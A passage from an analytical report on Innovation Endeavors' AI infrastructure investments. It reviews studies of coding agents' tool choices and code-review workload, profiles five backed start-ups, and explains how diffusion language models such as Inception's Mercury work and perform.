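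Models also favour their makers' products. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models linked to a provider with three independent ones on 20 programming tasks that several cloud providers' services could handle. Six of the ten favoured their own provider by a statistically significant margin, and the largest margin was 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents on a whole project, the largest margin rose to 39.2 points. An early choice often persisted into later files that didn't depend on it, 90.3% of the time in the most extreme case. Customers for Auchenberg's sovereign infrastructure would therefore have to tell their agents which providers to use.

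Different models also tend to prefer the same tools, according to *BiasBusters* (2025). In *The Invisible Hand* (2025), seven models used Google's services in more than 78% of the programs they wrote for speech recognition. If most agents prefer the same tools, a few suppliers will get most of the sales, and the specialised companies that Treybig and Auchenberg hope to fund will struggle.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026) comes closer to the situation in the essay. Amplifying, which sells such tests to tool makers, gave Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 810 requests such as "add caching" in four small projects. The agent wrote its own code in 21.4% of the cases where it made a clear choice, up from 11% for an older model. Stripe won every choice in payments, and GitHub Actions every choice in automated testing and release. But some newcomers did well, such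 as the database tool Drizzle, which beat the better-known Prisma 13 to 1.

Neon came up in a third of the database answers but was never the first choice, because the agent chose PostgreSQL and left the choice of host for later. In another case, the agent wrote its own login system because Supabase required an account that only a person could create. A start-up could fix that, so Treybig and Auchenberg are right that making a product easy for agents to use can win customers. But the agent's growing tendency to write its own code threatens makers of simple tools.

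Treybig and Auchenberg's main evidence for the change is that many start-ups they work with get more than 40% of their leads from coding models' recommendations. They don't name the start-ups or explain how they counted. A lead is also only a possible customer, and in these cases a human engineer received the recommendation. Models may also use different tools from the ones they recommend. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found that older models' recommendations poorly predicted which tools they used in their own code.

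No agent in these experiments was asked to test ten databases on a customer's own data. An agent that did so might choose well, but the customer would have to request the test and pay for it.

### Code review and finished software

Treybig and Auchenberg's claim that code review is becoming the bottleneck has good support. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, average monthly pull requests (proposed code changes) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. The company's total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

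The company handled this mainly by automating reviews. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became thinner, with reviewers leaving written comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That is reassuring, but the reversal rate would not reveal working code that will be hard to maintain later.

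He and his colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it did not limit spending on AI tools. They estimate that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5, and attribute the rest of the doubling to other changes over the period. Treybig and Auchenberg write that existing tools assume software development 1,000 times slower than it is today, a far larger difference than any at this company.

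The gains shrink further before they reach customers. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI tools raised commits by up to 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. The release figure excludes the most independent agents because they can't release software themselves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*). Without those agents, commits still rose by 140%.

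Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain the difference by how poorly extra code replaces human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which is low, between what one stage produces and the human effort at the next. The standard formula shows what this means. If code and effort count equally and both start at 1, then:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. Doubling the code without more human effort raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. A tool that speeds up review or testing would therefore be worth more than another that writes code, which supports the firm's interest in rebuilding those tools.

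Demirer, Musolff and Yang found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they studied, but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months. They could not measure the software that companies write for themselves, and much of the code Treybig expects agents to write would never reach an app store.

### The size of the market

Treybig and Auchenberg end by predicting that the infrastructure market will grow 1,000-fold or more. They give no calculation, starting figure or date. If companies now spend $100 billion a year on infrastructure, 1,000 times as much would be $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy. They also make a far more modest forecast of hundreds of new companies worth several billion dollars each. Three hundred companies at $5 billion each would be worth $1.5 trillion in total.

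They may be thinking of agents' use of infrastructure, which could grow far faster than spending on it. Treybig's own example is Turbopuffer, a search database that won customers by charging less than a hundredth of what older products cost. A customer who runs 100 times as many searches at a hundredth of the price spends the same as before.

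## Five AI infrastructure companies the firm backed

Innovation Endeavors announced its investments in Continual, Bauplan, Extend, Mesa and Inception between June 2022 and November 2025, before Treybig and Auchenberg published their six trends. The firm led all of these funding rounds except Inception's, which Menlo Ventures led.

### Continual: predictions from the data warehouse

Continual let data analysts train machine learning models without help from specialist engineers. It ran on top of a data warehouse, a database that collects a company's records for analysis. To predict which customers would cancel, for example, an analyst wrote a query in SQL, the standard database language, that listed past customers, what the company knew about them and whether they had cancelled. Continual trained a model on the resulting table, made a prediction for each current customer and retrained the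 model as new records arrived.

The firm led Continual's Series A in June 2022 and explained its reasons in *Operational machine learning for the modern data stack*. Co-founder Tristan Zajonc had run technology for the machine learning division of the data company Cloudera, where he saw customers struggle to put even simple forecasts into use. The tool dbt had already let analysts do data engineering that once took a specialist team, and the firm expected Continual to do the same for machine learning. Early customers included the clothing company Veronica Beard and Aurora Solar.

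OpenAI released ChatGPT less than six months later. Companies still needed to predict cancellations from a table of numbers, but language models gave them an easier way to start using AI, and coding agents can now write the training program. In April 2025, Treybig wrote that foundation models had let nearly every software engineer build AI features, and that preparing the data was now the hard part.

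It is unclear whether Continual survived this change. None of the six companies Innovation Endeavors features under computing infrastructure fits Continual's description, though the firm lists only some of its companies there.

### Bauplan: data pipelines on branches

Bauplan is a service that runs data pipelines. A programmer writes each step as an ordinary Python function or SQL query, and Bauplan finds a machine to run it on. Treybig explained in *Meet Bauplan* that most programmers could use a language model, but few knew how to run the clusters of machines that prepare large amounts of data.

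The founders had hoped to build on existing services that run functions on demand, such as Amazon's Lambda. They found that limits on memory and running time ruled out serious data work, so they built their own system. Treybig expected single machines with large memories to replace many clusters.

According to NeuronFeed, a directory of start-ups, the team can run each pipeline on a branch of the data and merge the results only when satisfied. A branch protects only the data, so discarding it won't undo a pipeline's other actions, such as emailing customers.

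Innovation Endeavors led Bauplan's seed round in April 2025. Treybig puts the round at $7.3 million, while Bauplan says it was $7.5 million. The broadcaster MFE-MediaForEurope was an early customer, and its head of data technology said developers without data experience could now build finished data products. Treybig wrote that Bauplan was often 10 to 100 times more cost-effective than the alternatives, but he gave no comparison.

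In his announcement, he presented Bauplan as a tool for ordinary software engineers and did not mention agents. Two months later, he recommended it for agents' data pipelines. Branches are useful to both engineers and agents, so the investment fits the 2026 thesis even though the firm first justified it on other grounds.

### Extend: turning documents into data

Extend's software turns documents such as scanned invoices into structured data, meaning named fields that another program can use. A model reads the page, including any tables, handwriting and signatures. Other parts of the system sort documents by type, split files that contain several documents and extract the fields the customer wants. The system sends low-confidence values to a person to check.

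In June 2025 the firm led Extend's combined $17 million seed and Series A funding, with Y Combinator, Homebrew and Character also investing. Byatnal (2025), in *Extend Raises $17 Million to Build the Document Processing Cloud*, argued that even 99% accuracy may be too low in fields such as healthcare and finance. If a model reads 99% of the entries on an invoice correctly and its errors are independent, only about 82% of invoices with 20 entries will have no errors. Customers would save little time if they had to check every entry, so much of Extend's value lies in identifying the entries that are likely to be wrong.

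Treybig said he invested in Extend because it combined language models with the other tools needed to process documents reliably. That matches his advice to start-ups to improve the software around a model before training one.

Extend named Brex, Square, Checkr and Flatiron Health among its customers. Brex's chief executive said Extend did better than every alternative Brex had tested, including foundation models used directly. Byatnal, Extend's chief executive, said the company had positive cash flow and several million dollars in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions), according to *Extend raises $17 million to build ‘document processing cloud’* (Francis, 2025). Extend therefore had paying customers before the round, which is better evidence of demand than the money it raised. The main risk is that general models will read documents well enough for customers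 to need less of the surrounding software. In May 2026, Treybig and Auchenberg still named Extend as one of three examples of the firm's infrastructure work.

### Mesa: software development with coding agents

Mesa launched in November 2025 with agents that review proposed code changes. They are meant to catch changes that work but don't fit the overall design. The agents learn a company's code and its engineers' preferences, and the company decides when each one runs. A company might have one agent check every change to its payment system against its refund rules, but skip changes to its help pages.

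The firm led Mesa's seed round, for an undisclosed amount. In *Meet Mesa*, Treybig wrote that he had followed the effects of AI-written code for several years but had met only teams building single tools for testing or checking. Mesa's founders wanted to redesign the whole process. He argued that Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code, was not made for thousands of agents editing the same project, and that it should record which changes came from AI so that a company could test those more strictly.

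Treybig wrote that several companies, which he didn't name, were using Mesa instead of better-known review tools, although Mesa was less than six months old. The developers in He et al.'s study did have far more code to review, but their employer had already automated much of that work, so Mesa faced established competition.

Mesa's product seems to have changed since then. In his May 2026 essay on how agents use systems, Treybig cited Mesa, Neon and Bauplan as examples of branching, which suggests that Mesa now also stores code or files for agents. It is unclear whether code review is still its main business.

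### Inception and diffusion language models

Inception develops Mercury, a series of language models that generate many tokens at once. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell and Aditya Grover of UCLA founded the company in 2024. Menlo Ventures led its $50 million round in November 2025, according to insideHPC's *Inception raises 50m for diffusion LLMs* (2025). Innovation Endeavors and the venture arms of NVIDIA and Microsoft also invested. Innovation Endeavors credits Treybig with leading its investment, which must mean that he handled it within the firm.

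In *Meet Inception*, Treybig gave speed as his main reason for investing. He expected every kind of work software to include an assistant that responds instantly to whatever the user does, as code editors already do when they suggest the next line. The firm also knew Kuleshov, who had co-founded Afresh, another company it backed.

Mercury is a transformer, the neural network design that most language models use, although Treybig called Mercury probably the first major change in language model architecture since the transformer. *Mercury*, Inception's technical report (Khanna, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2025), explains that diffusion changes how a model learns and generates text, and that developers can use it with various network designs.

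Most language models are autoregressive, which means they generate one token at a time from left to right. Each token takes a full pass through the network, which can't start until the previous token is finished. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks or random tokens and improves the whole row over several passes.

Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe a simple version called masked diffusion:

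1. During training, a program takes a real text and chooses a masking rate, t, between 0 and 1. It hides each token with probability t.
2. The model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides, and the program adjusts the model to make the correct tokens more likely.
3. To write something new, the model starts with every position hidden. It predicts them all, keeps a few of the predictions and repeats the process until no blanks remain.

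Training tries to maximise this quantity for each text x:

average over t and z of [(1/t) × log p(x | z)]

Here z is the partly hidden text and p(x | z) is the probability the model gives to the correct hidden tokens. Dividing by the rate t corrects for how many tokens are hidden. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a rate of 0.2 hides about 200, and their total log-probability is multiplied by 5. A rate of 0.5 hides about 500, and the total is multiplied by 2. Both totals are thus scaled as though the model had predicted all 1,000 tokens. The result is a lower bound on the log-probability the model gives to the whole text, which researchers can compare with an autoregressive model's.

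Writing tokens in parallel causes errors, because the model chooses each token in a pass independently of the others. If "she sells" and "they sell" are both likely, it may write "she sell". It makes fewer of these mistakes if it keeps only its most confident predictions. Basic masked diffusion can't repair a mistake, because it never changes a token it has filled in. Newer methods allow repairs by hiding some tokens again, or by starting from random tokens that the model can replace in any pass. Treybig hoped that diffusion models would correct their own reasoning, but whether they can depends on the method.

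*ParallelBench* (2025) tested an early Mercury model on tasks that expose the problem. Mercury reversed lists perfectly, since the right word for each position depends only on the original list. It had more trouble than most autoregressive models producing a Latin square, a grid in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. When a model fills two cells of a row in the same pass, it can easily put the same symbol in both.

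### How fewer passes save time

Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to estimate the saving. DiffusionGemma, an open model that generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, produces about 20 tokens per pass. Each pass takes 3.2 times as long as a pass of Gemma 4, the autoregressive model Google made it from.

**Illustration: writing 1,000 tokens for one user**

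| | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per pass | 1 | 20 |
| Passes needed | 1,000 | 50 |
| Time per pass (autoregressive = 1) | 1 | 3.2 |
| Total time | 1,000 | 160 |

Diffusion is about six times faster in this example. Google measured a larger speedup, 7.1 times, because every pass also has a fixed delay of about a millisecond, which adds up over 1,000 short passes. Diffusion was 4.8 times faster than a version of Gemma 4 that guesses a few tokens ahead and then checks them. Mercury's figures may differ.

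A diffusion model saves time by using arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. When an autoregressive model serves one person, the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's weights (its internal numbers) from memory and comparatively little on arithmetic. A diffusion model fetches the weights far less often but does more arithmetic. DiffusionGemma recalculates all 256 positions in a block on each of around 12 passes, so it does roughly 12 times as much arithmetic per token as an autoregressive model.

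A busy provider can use the same spare capacity by grouping customers' requests. In Google's tests, Gemma 4 began to produce more tokens in total than DiffusionGemma at around 32 simultaneous requests. Google had not tuned DiffusionGemma for large groups, so it may improve. But the result casts doubt on Khanna and colleagues' prediction that diffusion will greatly reduce the cost of inference, though the case that it will give faster answers is much stronger.

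### Mercury's speed and quality

The first Mercury models wrote code. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured 1,109 tokens a second for Mercury Coder Mini and 737 for the larger Mercury Coder Small, both on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Claude 3.5 Haiku generated 61 tokens a second and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 201. The Claude and Gemini figures are medians for commercial services, so differences in hardware and traffic probably explain part of the gap.

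The Mercury Coder models were close in quality to other small models. On LiveCodeBench, a test of harder programming problems, Mercury Coder Small scored 25%, compared with 23% for GPT-4o Mini, 31% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 38% for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Programmers also compared code suggestions from different models on the site Copilot Arena, where Mercury Coder Mini tied for second place and was the fastest. Khanna and colleagues write that its average delay was 25 milliseconds, but their table gives 0.25 seconds, which is ten times longer. The table's figure fits their comparison with GPT-4o Mini. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, got almost the same rating with a delay of 0.31 seconds, so Mercury's advantage over the best conventional rival was small for short suggestions.

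Mercury 2, which Inception released in February 2026, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Inception claimed a speed of 1,009 tokens a second on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. In outside tests of the public service, Google measured about 600 tokens a second, and Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2 APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* lists 455, with a wait of 5.55 seconds before the answer begins. Customers therefore got roughly half the advertised speed, which was still faster than most conventional models.

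Google also compared Mercury 2's quality with that of its own models. The scores below are percentages, and each model could reason before answering.

| Test | Mercury 2 | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 91.7 | 69.1 | 88.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 79.4 | 69.1 | 77.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 75.2 | 73.2 | 82.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 48.9 | 47.6 | 64.8 |
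| Natural2Code (Google's private programming test) | 79.1 | 94.0 | 96.3 |
| *Tokens per second* | 600 | 1,479 | 303 |

Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 in competition mathematics and on the public programming test, but did worse in science and general reasoning. Its low score on Natural2Code, Google's private test, is harder to interpret. Mercury's training data may have included questions from the public test, or Natural2Code may suit Google's models.

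DiffusionGemma can also generate text one token at a time, so the effect of parallel generation on accuracy can be tested more directly. With the same weights, it scored 84.2% on AIME one token at a time and 69.1% in parallel. Google converted it from an existing model, and a model trained for diffusion from the start might lose less accuracy.

Inception released two more models in autumn 2026. Its *Diffusion at Scale* introduced Mercury 3 in October. The model is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury, accepts a million tokens of context and writes 1,068 tokens a second. It outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times faster. These are among OpenAI's and Anthropic's cheaper models, so Inception still competes on speed with small models rather than with the most capable ones. According to Hiner's *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends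 AI economics* (2026), Inception also had groups of Mercury 3 agents work on the model itself, and they made it 16% faster.

### Inception's customers and competitors

Companies are using Mercury partly as Treybig expected. Ermon reports in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that OpenCall, which makes telephone agents, reduced its median response time to about 170 milliseconds, a pause that a caller would hardly notice.

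Treybig had contrasted Mercury with the long-running agents that most developers were building, but some agents of that kind also use it. Augment Code, which makes a coding agent, uses Mercury to shorten the record of a long session so that the main model can continue. Switching to Mercury cut the wait from about 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%. A single search request can need dozens of small model calls, so delays also add up there when each call has to wait for the one before.

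Ermon also writes that usage has grown more than tenfold since Mercury 2 came out, though he gives no starting figure. Inception's prices are a poor guide to its costs, because it launched Mercury 2.5 at 80% off and Mercury 3 at half price.

Competitors can now copy much of the approach. Google converted Gemma 4 to a diffusion model with less than 10% of the tokens it used to train the original, and anyone can download the result and use it commercially. NVIDIA, whose venture arm invested in Inception, has released open diffusion models of its own. Some research found diffusion models trained from scratch need 16 times as much computing as conventional models to predict text equally well. Kuleshov and colleagues point out that later work reduced the computing needed, but conversion still favours companies that already own a strong conventional model. Inception will have to stay ahead through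 the quality of its models and its service to customers.

### Other holdings

The firm's other infrastructure companies include Kong, whose software manages requests between programs, and Responsive, which runs programs that process data as it arrives. Dosu makes an assistant for software documentation. Capsule, a video editor, and AlphaSense, a search service for business research that the firm backed in 2019, are applications rather than infrastructure. Innovation Endeavors' latest announced investment as of mid-June 2026 was in Soffi, and it is unclear whether the firm has backed more AI infrastructure companies since.
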